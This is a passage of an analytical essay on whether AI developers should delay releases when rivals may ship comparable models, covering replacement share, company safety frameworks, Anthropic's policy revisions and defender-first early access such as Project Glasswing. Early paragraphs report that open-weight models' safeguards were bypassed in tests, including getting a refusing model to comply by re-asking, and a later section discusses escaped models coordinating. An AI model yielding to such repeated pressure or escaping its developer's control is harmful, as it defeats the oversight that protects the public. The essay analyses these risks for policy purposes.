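A rival that has repaired the same flaw, or guards against it equally well, doesn't undo what the company gained by waiting.

Safeguards against misuse have been easy to bypass in tests of recent open-weight models. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's protected models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, AISI could usually get it to comply just by asking again a few times. Z.ai at first restricted GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, according to Axios, but a developer can no longer restrict access once it publishes the weights.

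If a rival model, closed or open, has on average a 50% chance of having equivalent safeguards, then with a single rival and an average wait of five months, q over a year falls from 0.91 to about 0.45. Waiting is then worth about 18, roughly the same as when the rival's model had only a 50% chance of sharing the flaw.

This is too optimistic if several rivals are close behind, because only one of them has to release an unfixed model. If comparable models keep arriving every five months on average and half of them lack the fix, an unfixed model arrives about every ten months. The chance that at least one arrives within a year is then 0.70, which makes waiting roughly no better or worse than releasing now.

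## Whether a rival's model replaces the harm or adds to it

Even when a rival is likely to release an unfixed model, the value of waiting depends on the replacement share, s. In the numerical example, with q at 0.9, waiting is worth about −15 if s is 0.9 and 50 if s is 0. Benchmarks give a company some idea of how far its rivals trail, but they don't measure s, which the company has to estimate from how each kind of harm occurs.

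### The case for counting the rival's model

Suppose 100 criminals want a model's help breaking into company networks, and anyone can download an equally capable model with no working safeguards. A company delays its own model for three months to build a filter against such requests. If 95 of the criminals use the other model, the filter stops at most five. During the delay, the company's ordinary customers go without the model, including people who would have used it to defend their networks. The engineers who build the filter could have spent those months on a flaw that no other model shares.

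The delay may even do harm. Customers tired of waiting may sign up with the less careful rival, so more people end up using the model with weaker protections. A company that cared only about preventing harm would have to consider this. Williams and colleagues, who criticise how companies use the argument, agree that it seems reasonable to scale back protections when a similarly capable model lacks them.

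The spread of the concept of marginal risk in the AI field has been linked to several works, including *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues. The concept suits open-weight models particularly well because nobody can recall one after its release, so it matters a great deal what the release adds to the tools people already have.

The answer depends on the baseline, as Alaga and Chen stressed in *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (2025). Suppose a novice's chance of carrying out an attack is 2% with the models of 2023, 20% with a rival's latest model, and 21% once the company's own model is also available. The company can report a marginal risk of 19 percentage points if its baseline is the 2023 models, or one percentage point if its baseline includes the rival's model.

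Regulators have not fully settled which comparison companies may use. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies compare themselves with open models when deciding on security measures. It is less clear whether they may do the same for safety measures.

### Misuse

The argument fits misuse best, because an attacker often needs only one model. Even so, Williams and colleagues say a company can lower its safeguards to a rival's level without adding to the risk only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both.

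Attackers may not realise that an existing model could help them, since developers don't always publicise dangerous abilities. Some will choose the best-known model even if a more obscure one would serve them better. If the company behind the best-known model drops its safeguards, some attackers will succeed who would otherwise have failed. Someone used to a chat service may also struggle to switch to an open-weight model, which requires suitable computers and some technical skill to run. Attackers who manage it face few further obstacles, as AISI's tests of such models showed.

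These conditions give a rough way to estimate s. Suppose 100 attackers would use the company's model if it came out with the flaw. If the company fixes the flaw first, 80 of them know of the rival's unfixed model, and 60 of those manage to run it. Those 60 get the same help anyway and the fix stops the other 40, so s is 0.6. With q still at 0.9, waiting is worth about 7 instead of −15.

Using two models together can lower s further. Williams and colleagues think a second model would probably help attackers further, and cite *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt. For example, one model might be better at finding weaknesses in software and another at writing programs that exploit them. If 10 of the 60 attackers could do twice as much damage with both models, the fix would prevent the harm of 50 attackers, so s would be 0.5 and waiting would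 be worth 14.

If combining models helps attackers enough, two models do more than twice the harm of one, and s falls below zero. At s = −0.25, waiting is worth about 68, which is more than it would be worth without a rival.

The replacement share for misuse probably rises over time because news of an unguarded model spreads and people build versions that are easier to run. A company's safeguards may therefore stop many attackers in the first weeks after a rival's release but few a year later.

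### Accidents

A model can cause accidents without an attacker, for example by giving someone dangerous medical advice, feeding a delusion or assisting a suicide attempt. These accidents become more common as more people use the model, so Williams and colleagues expect total harm to rise if a second company exposes its users to the same flaw. They think the same may be true of structural risks, which arise from how AI changes institutions and incentives.

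The size of the increase depends on how many of the second company's users are new. Suppose either model would have 10 million users on its own, and the two together would have 14 million. Releasing the second model exposes 4 million more people, and its other 6 million potential users would have used the first model anyway, so s is 0.6. It would be 0 if the two companies had entirely different customers, and 1 if everyone who couldn't get the company's model used the rival's, in which case the delay would protect nobody.

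For accidents, s depends largely on how readily customers switch. Software developers on the OpenRouter marketplace move to newer models within weeks, so replacement is probably higher among them than among large businesses. Counting users also leaves out how much each person uses the models. Someone who takes medical advice from two flawed models and asks twice as many questions as before runs about twice the risk.

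### Loss of control

Suppose a flawed model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control and causing a catastrophe. Williams and colleagues point out that two such models could double the chance. If the two chances are independent, the combined chance is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, slightly below 2% because the case where both models fail is counted only once. The replacement share is then 0.01, and waiting is worth about 49 even though the rival will probably release.

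More generally, let r be each model's independent chance of causing a catastrophe that can happen only once. With both models, the chance is

1 − (1 − r)² = r × (2 − r)

so s is equal to r. The rival's model replaces much of the risk only if a catastrophe is already likely. If r is 0.5, for example, the chance with both models is 75% and s is 0.5.

Tan's argument about shared catastrophes suits a race that only one company can win, but if two companies run flawed models for years, each adds to the chance of a catastrophe.

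The models' chances of failing may not be independent. If developers train them by similar methods, they could fail in the same circumstances, and the second would then add less risk. But Williams and colleagues also worry that escaped models could exchange code and strategies, which would make two of them more than twice as dangerous as one.

A single model may pose all these risks, so a company needs to estimate s separately for each risk. The fact that hackers can use other models does not justify weak protection against loss of control.

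### What company policies allow

Several leading companies reserve the right to take competitors into account. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Most of these passages concern safeguards rather than release dates, but the same reasoning applies to a delay, since a company often needs that time to add a safeguard.

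In April 2025, OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its Preparedness Framework, which was first published in 2023. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

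In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of certain protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but it could still relax security for a model whose capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. It also said its security recommendations would have limited social value unless the entire field followed them.

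Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this means that if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would be critical, because the catastrophe would be possible with the other one. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

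Microsoft considers what a model adds to the tools already available, including open-weight models. Amazon compares its models with public research and existing tools such as internet search, and those tools might include competitors' models. Of the six companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic explained in their frameworks why they used competitors as a baseline.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic has revised its rules for loosening safeguards more than once. In 2023, the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor coming close to causing a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. A broader clause, added in October 2024 and still present in version 2.2 of May 2025, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of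 Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and make the case for regulation to the US government.

Under those rules, Anthropic started from a high level of protection, which it could lower if competitors were lax. Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company now starts from a lower level and goes further only if others do or if it has a clear lead. It kept the protections it already had in place but dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable.

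Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It had found its capability thresholds much more ambiguous than expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were out before the results came in. Governments had also acted slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve the strictest protections alone. RAND, an American research institute, describes its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

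The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds the argument that if one developer paused to improve safety while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also warns that more careful companies could then no longer carry out their research on safety.

In version 2.2, Anthropic relied on a high replacement share, since its own model would add only a little to an existing risk. The newer argument is mainly about the influence and research opportunities a company loses if delay makes it fall behind. It can apply even to harms that add up completely, if that loss is large enough. In the numerical example with s at 0, releasing now is better only if the loss, C, rises from 30 to more than 80.

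Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. An appendix sets out what the company will do in three situations:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
| --- | --- |
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
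| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their protections, and delay as long as this requires |
| A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

Both promises to delay apply when q is low, either because no competitor is close behind or because those that are close are careful. The appendix doesn't promise a delay when a competitor is close and its safeguards are weak or unknown, even for harms that the competitor's model would not replace. Anthropic remains free to pause in that case and writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

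A "highly capable" model is, roughly, one that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had reached the threshold, but it was uncertain. Reaching the threshold would not by itself oblige Anthropic to delay, because both promises also depend on evidence about competitors.

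Anthropic also set rules for decisions that rest on marginal risk. If it considers the absolute risk from the industry's models high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with other developers, it must explain in a published risk report how its capabilities and protections compare with competitors', how this affected the decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the report must be approved by both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company.

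### The dispute over a broken promise

Many people had understood the earlier policy as a promise to stop. Anthropic had described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protections. When version 3.0 came out, critics accused the company of breaking its word, and some said people had made career decisions because of the commitment. Williams and Freund note that the clause about competitors had always made the commitment conditional. But the clause was in a footnote, and Anthropic did not correct the widespread impression that the commitment was binding.

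Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, replied that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of such policies and that he had always expected them to change a great deal. He regretted that the original had given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. He also thought the commitment was distorting the company's assessment of risk, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have had severe consequences, which gave staff a reason to conclude that it had not.

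Karnofsky also rejects the idea that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by going ahead. He believes that some companies close behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity. He accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but doubts that anyone can specify them well enough in advance to make a binding commitment.

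This is a better answer to critics who say the old commitment was wise than to those who say it was a promise. If a company can rewrite a commitment once it becomes hard to keep, outsiders can't rely on it when they need it. Williams and Freund also argue that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have prompted others to act. They doubt that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while defending a release would have the same effect. Karnofsky expects that, in the political climate of early 2026, a pause would instead make the company look alarmist and make it easier for its competitors to raise money and recruit.

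Williams and Freund compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and fallen behind. It could have formally kept the promise but used the clause about competitors when needed, which would have tempted it to understate its own contribution to the risk. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. Their first reaction to the change was negative, but they came to prefer the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They still fear that other companies will weaken their own policies without becoming more open in return.

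Events later in 2026 gave each side some support. In October, Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), interpreted Anthropic's stock-market filing to mean that the company would not slow development on its own. A month later, Anthropic did slow down, delaying the training of its next model by six weeks, so a company can evidently hold back for that long without a written obligation. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that they lose ground to competitors when they slow down.

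Anthropic does less alone than it recommends for all developers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try waiting 14 days, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026).

The change of policy matters most when Anthropic knows little about its competitors. Under version 2.2, it had to keep its safeguards unless it concluded that a competitor lacked equivalent ones. Under the present appendix, it has no duty to delay unless it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors.

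### Judging a competitor's model

Companies often know little about each other. Before lowering its safeguards because of a rival, a company has to judge the rival's capabilities and safeguards, and how its own decision would affect total risk. Williams and colleagues found that companies' frameworks don't describe how they make these judgments.

A company can have difficulty judging even its own models' capabilities, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4. For a competitor's model, it may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete, exaggerated, or based on different methods. If it overestimates the rival's model, it may remove a safeguard when attackers have no real alternative. It could make this mistake with GLM-5.3, for example, by looking only at how well the model finds software vulnerabilities. Joint testing could reduce such mistakes, and OpenAI and Anthropic have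 already evaluated each other's models.

A company judging a rival's safeguards risks underestimating them. Companies keep some protections secret so that attackers and competitors can't study them. They apply others before release, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data, and these may not be obvious from the model's behaviour. Two companies can also achieve the same protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues add that developers seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well their own safeguards work, let alone anyone else's. Safeguards on open-weight models are easier to judge because outsiders can download the models and try to remove the protections.

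The company must then decide whether lowering its own safeguards would noticeably increase total risk. To do this, it must estimate s for each kind of harm and decide how large an increase is acceptable. OpenAI's condition excludes a "meaningful" increase, and Anthropic's earlier clause referred to a "small" one, but neither word gives a number. Bias can affect all these judgments. A company may overrate its own protections and underrate its competitors', especially when it is losing customers to them.

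In the numerical example, with s and q both at 0.9, releasing now is better than waiting by about 15. But if the rival's model can't do the harm, or has good protections against it, waiting would have been better by 50. So releasing now is the better choice only if the company is more than 77% sure of its assessment. If that assessment depends on three independent judgments, each needs to be about 92% reliable. At 80% each, all three would be right only about half the time.

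This calculation assumes that any mistake is total, but smaller errors do less damage. For example, if the company assumes that s is 0.9 when it is really 0.6, releasing now is worse than waiting by about 7. The required confidence also depends on the stakes. If C were 60 instead of 30, releasing now would be better by about 45 if the company were right, and waiting would be better by 20 if it were wrong. The company would then need to be only about 31% sure it was right to justify releasing now.

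### How small increases add up

Even accurate judgments can lead to a bad result when many companies make them. Suppose six companies each release a model that raises total risk by 5% from its level at the time, and each considers that increase too small to matter. After all six releases, total risk is 34% higher (1.05⁶ = 1.34). After three such rounds, it has more than doubled (1.05¹⁸ = 2.41), although no company exceeded its 5% limit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this "risk creep" in a warning that Williams and colleagues cite.

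A fixed baseline prevents small increases in risk from adding up. If six companies each had to keep total risk within 5% of its 2023 level, the first 5% increase would use up the whole allowance. Anthropic uses a fixed baseline in one of its thresholds, which concerns help with new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The threshold depends on whether a model can replace rare experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit, for example if only the best models of 2023 existed. However, a fixed baseline doesn't show whether one company's restraint would help. Other companies' models may already have pushed total risk far above the limit, and a latecomer's delay would then hardly reduce it.

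Standards can also fall quickly if companies match the least careful among them. Suppose five companies have equal numbers of users, and a flaw harms 1 user in 1,000 at each. One company cuts its protections, and the flaw now harms 10 in 1,000 of its users. The average across all users rises from 1 to 2.8 per 1,000. If the other four follow, it rises to 10. Most of the increase comes from the four that followed, though each could say it was no worse than a competitor.

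With misuse, companies can each judge their own model correctly and still fail to prevent a harm that they could have prevented together. Suppose that two companies' models have the same flaw, and that attackers need only one of them, so s is 1. The expected loss is 1000 if neither company or only one fixes the flaw, and zero if both do. Each company correctly finds that fixing only its own model would achieve nothing, so both may leave the flaw in place. Whether each is still responsible for the harm is a separate question, which lawyers and moral philosophers have studied.

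Such a problem calls for an agreement or law that binds both companies. Williams and Freund argue that if collective action is the real obstacle, Anthropic should by its own logic campaign harder for regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside AI companies, and limits on the pace of development. EconoTimes (2026) reports in *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* that Anthropic is also preparing its own policy on the pace of development, due by that date.

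### Staying above the rival's level

Defenders of competitor clauses can reply that attaching good conditions to them prevents this decline. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards above those of the less careful developer is meant to avoid a race to the bottom. If every company made and kept such a promise, companies could not keep undercutting one another, and standards would fall no further than the level of the first company to lower them.

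That level may still be very low. In the five-company example, suppose the four followers stay slightly more careful than the least careful one and harm 9 users in 1,000 instead of 10. The average is then 9.2, hardly better than 10 and far worse than the 2.8 when only one company cut its protections.

OpenAI's other main condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, offers more protection. If applied honestly, it would forbid the four companies from following, because harm would more than triple. It would allow them to relax a safeguard against misuse if nearly all attackers already had an equally good alternative. The condition is only as reliable as the company's estimate of s, which is a good reason to publish that estimate.

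Disclosure lets outsiders check the company's reasoning and warns customers and governments that protections have changed. But a company that explains in detail why a rival's model is just as dangerous and less well guarded may direct attackers to a model that some of them might not have known about. The company could avoid this by giving the details privately to regulators and independent reviewers, and publishing only its conclusion and the reasons for it.

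Independent reviewers matter because the company has an interest in the result. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the published version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Otherwise, as Williams and Freund point out, the company still largely assesses itself.

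Comparison with competitors can also raise standards. Anthropic's commitment to match better protections, where it can do so at similar cost, makes a careful competitor the benchmark instead of a careless one. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff. Amodei claims to have seen this in recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He gives no figures and has an obvious interest in the claim. Recruits and customers can only reward practices they know about, so a company that tests its models carefully but in secret would put little pressure on its rivals.

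## Whom a delay holds back: attackers, defenders and early access

Withholding a model delays only the people who have no other way to get the same help. A foreign intelligence agency might steal the model or train its own, but a small hospital's computer security staff can only wait. If the agency gets comparable help first, the delay has given it an advantage over the hospital.

The replacement share, s, reflects how many attackers can switch to another model. It leaves out the protection that defenders lose when they can't switch. That loss belongs in C, the cost of delay, but a company that thinks of C mainly as lost revenue will overlook it.

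### Who finds a substitute first

In Commey's model, skilled attackers will go to some trouble to find a substitute for the delayed AI, while opportunistic attackers use whatever is cheap and easy to get. The defenders are scattered across many organisations and include the volunteers who maintain free software.

If the company restricts its model, skilled attackers and defenders each find a substitute after a random time. Commey assumes constant rates of 0.95 a year for the attackers and 0.70 for the defenders, so their average waits are about 13 and 17 months. To compare the two groups, Commey adds up the time each can expect to have the capability, counting later years for less. With a discount rate of ρ, a group that finds substitutes at rate λ gets

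λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))

discounted years of access. With ρ = 0.35, this is 2.09 for the attackers and 1.90 for the defenders. An immediate release would give both groups 2.86. The expression always rises with λ, so restriction favours skilled attackers whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do, and favours defenders whenever they are the faster group.

A company may care more about a particular date than about a discounted total. After a year of restriction, 39% of the skilled attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack a substitute. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it would add more to the defenders' abilities than to the attackers'. The result can reverse at other rates. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, and a release adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers' abilities as to the defenders'.

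This argument doesn't settle the matter in favour of release, mainly because of opportunistic attackers. They rarely look for substitutes, so a release gives them almost the full capability at once. A delay may stop thousands of people who would have tried an attack only because it had become easy, even if it does little to stop an intelligence agency.

Commey also assumes that attackers and defenders find their substitutes independently. If the substitute is a rival's open-weight model, both groups can download it on the same day, and any advantage then depends on who can run it. Moonshot AI recommended at least 64 specialised chips to run its Kimi K3 model. A state agency can easily afford that, but the hospital would have to pay another company to run the model.

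### When open release beats controlled access

The faster attackers find substitutes, the less there is to gain from keeping a model under control. If the company publishes the weights, skilled attackers have the model from the first day, so their speed makes no difference. Commey calculates the speed at which open release becomes the better policy. In a simplified version of the model, where harm is proportional to the attackers' access,

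advantage of open release = A + (H / ρ) × λ / (λ + ρ)

Here A is the advantage of open release if skilled attackers would never find a substitute, and H is the harm they do per year once they have the capability. A is usually negative, because open release also helps opportunistic attackers and is irreversible.

For illustration, let H be 1, ρ be 0.35 and A be −2. The two policies are then equally good when λ is 0.82 a year, which means attackers wait about 15 months on average. Controlled access is better if their average wait is longer, and open release is better if it is shorter.

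Such a threshold may not exist. In this example, the second term cannot exceed 1/0.35 = 2.86, however fast the attackers are. If A is −3, because of widespread opportunistic misuse or a large irreversible loss, controlled access is better at any speed. If the benefits of open access are so large that A is positive, open release is always better. Someone who argues for release because attackers will soon have a substitute must therefore also show that the other harms of release are not too large.

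The threshold falls if many independent defenders protect things that a few selected ones would miss. A maintainer in Brazil may know local banking software that no large security company has examined.

When a hostile state has already stolen or trained an equivalent model, restriction takes nothing away from that state but still denies defenders a useful tool. Commey concludes that restriction is justified in this case only if it prevents enough misuse by others, and enough lasting damage, to outweigh the lost protection.

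### The chance that defenders finish first

A defender-first window is meant to avoid this choice between giving everyone the model and giving it to no one. Selected defenders use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their software before the public release. They gain a head start only if their fixes are in place before the window closes and before attackers find a substitute.

Suppose defenders finish at a constant rate μ, attackers find a substitute at rate λ, and the window lasts for a time τ. The chance that defenders finish in a short interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt) dt. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window gives the chance of success:

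∫ μe^(−(μ+λ)t) dt, from 0 to τ = μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The fraction μ/(μ+λ) is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit. The term in brackets is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

In Commey's example, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers need three months (λ = 4). A one-year window then succeeds with a probability of 0.111 × 0.989, or 11%. Extending the window would barely help, because even an unlimited one would succeed only 11.1% of the time. Halving the time defenders need would raise the chance to 20%. In Commey's main scenario, where defenders need about five months and attackers about 13, a one-year window succeeds 70% of the time.

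A company can announce a year of early access without knowing whether it will protect anyone. Commey therefore recommends basing the length of early access on results, such as tested patches and the number of important systems they cover, instead of setting a fixed period.

### Comparing four policies

Commey's full model compares the defender-first window with controlled access and the two kinds of open release. None of the four policies involves delaying release to repair the model. The danger is the capability itself, so only other people's defences can improve during a delay.

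In the main scenario, the best policy is a window of 1.72 years, which is only slightly better than immediately releasing open weights with safeguards. Commey warns against treating this length as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

To test how far this depends on the inputs, Commey tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen of them, including the attackers' speed, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of wide access. Each policy came out best in some of them:

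| Policy | Share of settings in which it is best |
| --- | --- |
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window, then open release | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with almost no safeguards | 6.8% |

These shares depend on ranges that Commey chose as illustrations rather than estimated from data, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of settings with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones, where safeguarded open weights are best in 33.4%. The window is best in 642 settings, but in 118 of those it beats the next policy by less than 0.01 units. The median margin across all settings is 0.227.

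Controlled access is best in 25.3% of settings when attackers are slowest to find substitutes and in 12.9% when they are fastest. The amount of opportunistic misuse matters more. Controlled access is best in 2.5% of settings in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest. As the benefits of wider access increase, the share of settings where controlled access is best falls from 31.5% to 6.5%. People who agree about how soon rivals will catch up may therefore still disagree about whether to release, because they expect different amounts of opportunistic misuse or different benefits from wider access.

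### A race between patches and attacks

*The Oracle's Gambit* describes in more detail what defenders and attackers do with a model. It presents a three-player game in which a laboratory first chooses when a defender and an attacker each get its new model. The two then compete over one or more software weaknesses, in rounds that each represent a week.

The defender has to find a weakness, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker only has to find the weakness and write an exploit, a program that uses the weakness. The attacker can also study a released patch to learn what it fixes, as GLM-5.3 did with the Firefox updates.

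Each step's chance of succeeding in a given week depends on which AI model the player has. Nobody has measured these chances directly, so the paper uses estimates from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which worked from published test results in five roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer. The average estimates for Claude Mythos Preview, with those for the older Claude Opus 4.6 in parentheses, were 31% (22%) for finding a weakness, 26% (14%) for writing an exploit, 31% (24%) for writing a patch and 37% (29%) for testing it.

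These figures show why a head start helps. A step with a 26% chance of success each week takes an average of 1/0.26, or almost four, weeks. If both sides use Mythos Preview on the same weakness, the attacker has an exploit after about 7 weeks and the defender ships a patch after about 10. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the exploit takes about 12 weeks, so the patch usually comes first.

Giving both sides a better model does little for the defender. When both move from GPT-4o, the oldest model in the study, to Mythos Preview, attacks become about a quarter more frequent and the defender's losses hardly change. A plain release delay withholds the new model from both sides, so neither gains an advantage. The delay therefore doesn't help the defender while it lasts, unless the company uses the time to make the model itself safer.

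For each of four successive model releases, the paper drew 150 sets of abilities from the panel's estimates. Giving the defender early access was the laboratory's best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the model, and the share was highest for Mythos Preview. For that model, the best early-access window was 24 rounds, or 168 days, which lowered the defender's losses by about a quarter compared with an immediate public release.

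The general finding is more reliable than the number of days. The 168 days come from a version of the game with two weaknesses, and with only one weakness the best window is half as long. The researchers had no data on what delay costs a laboratory, so they chose a value in the range where the decision was not trivial. The draws varied the estimated abilities but not this cost. The same language model played all five roles, which are likely to share its errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent experts.

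### Adding a rival to the game

*The Oracle's Gambit* does not model a rival laboratory, so its attackers stay a generation behind until the early-access window closes. In reality, a rival may give attackers a comparable model while the window is still open.

If attackers wait an average of five months for a substitute, only about a third of them would still lack one after 168 days. If the substitute is a rival's public model, they all get access at once, so the figure is better read as a one-in-three chance that none of them has it yet. With an average wait of nine months, that chance would be 54%.

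A rival also makes the later part of a window less valuable than the earlier part. With the five-month average, attackers would be without a substitute for about 102 of the 168 days. About 65 of these would fall in the first 84 days and 37 in the last 84, although the laboratory loses the same amount from each day of delay. The best window should therefore be shorter than in the game, unless defenders need the extra time to finish.

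Anthropic announced its early-access programme for Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, so a 168-day window would have closed on September 22. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 before then, though it restricted access at first.

### Project Glasswing

*Project Glasswing* (2026), the programme Anthropic announced that day, has since become a large practical test of early access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, one of several models that companies held back in 2026, to organisations that look after important software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, along with more than 40 further organisations. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and said the aim was to give defenders a "head start".

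Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had the most striking early success. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that its developers had found with an early version of Mythos Preview. The same kind of work with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of the 271 vulnerabilities as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla's AI search uncovered one flaw that was 20 years old. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code.

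The new model accounts for only part of the increase from 22 to 271, because Mozilla had also improved its methods. It had already built a system for finding, checking and tracking bugs with publicly available models, and could switch to Mythos Preview when it got access. An organisation without such a system would probably have spent part of the window building one. It is also unclear how many attacks the fixes prevented. Mozilla generally doesn't test whether a bug could be used in a real attack, and attackers usually need to combine several bugs to take over the browser.

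### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

Other defenders moved more slowly. Anthropic reported in its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. It had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Outside experts, and occasionally Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of the apparently serious findings from that scan, and about 91% were real. But only 75 of the 530 serious bugs Anthropic had reported to the projects' maintainers had a patch.

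Anthropic pointed out that it was still early and that some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it. It also acknowledged a shortage of people to verify findings and write patches. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report bugs more slowly.

Companies that fixed their own code were faster, patching over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already public. Anthropic says this was largely because they didn't have to go through volunteer maintainers. If so, defenders who control their own code can fix many vulnerabilities with a public model, while others may struggle to use even the best one.

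By November, critics were faulting the project for its backlog. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities, counted 37,966 reported findings, only 217 of them marked as fixed (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) brought the criticism to a wider audience.

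At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported a higher patch rate, with 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects. That is about 12%, compared with 0.6% in VulnCheck's earlier count. The two counts evidently cover different sets of findings, and VulnCheck's probably includes many that nobody has yet verified. Even by the higher figure, most of the known vulnerabilities had no confirmed patch almost eight months after the project began.

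Neither count includes the partners' work on their own software, which they may fix without publishing details. The low number of public patches therefore doesn't mean the project failed, but it does show that defenders given early access can find weaknesses much faster than those weaknesses get fixed.

More staff for this work might therefore help defenders more than a longer window would. In July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks and prioritises vulnerabilities found with AI and passes them to defenders. Commey notes that the announcement included no figures for how quickly anyone repairs them.

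### What early access is worth with a rival

When defenders repair their software, it becomes safer against the rival's model as well as the company's. This gives early access an advantage over an ordinary delay when a rival is close behind.

In the numerical example, with s and q both at 0.9, releasing now led to an expected harm of 109 units. Let w be the chance that defenders finish before attackers get either model. If their patches prevent all the harm, and if finishing late achieves nothing, early access is worth

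109 × w − 30

This is positive if w is above about 28%. An ordinary delay was worth about −15 under the same assumptions.

The formula for the window gives w. The table shows w for a 168-day window, by how long each side takes on average.

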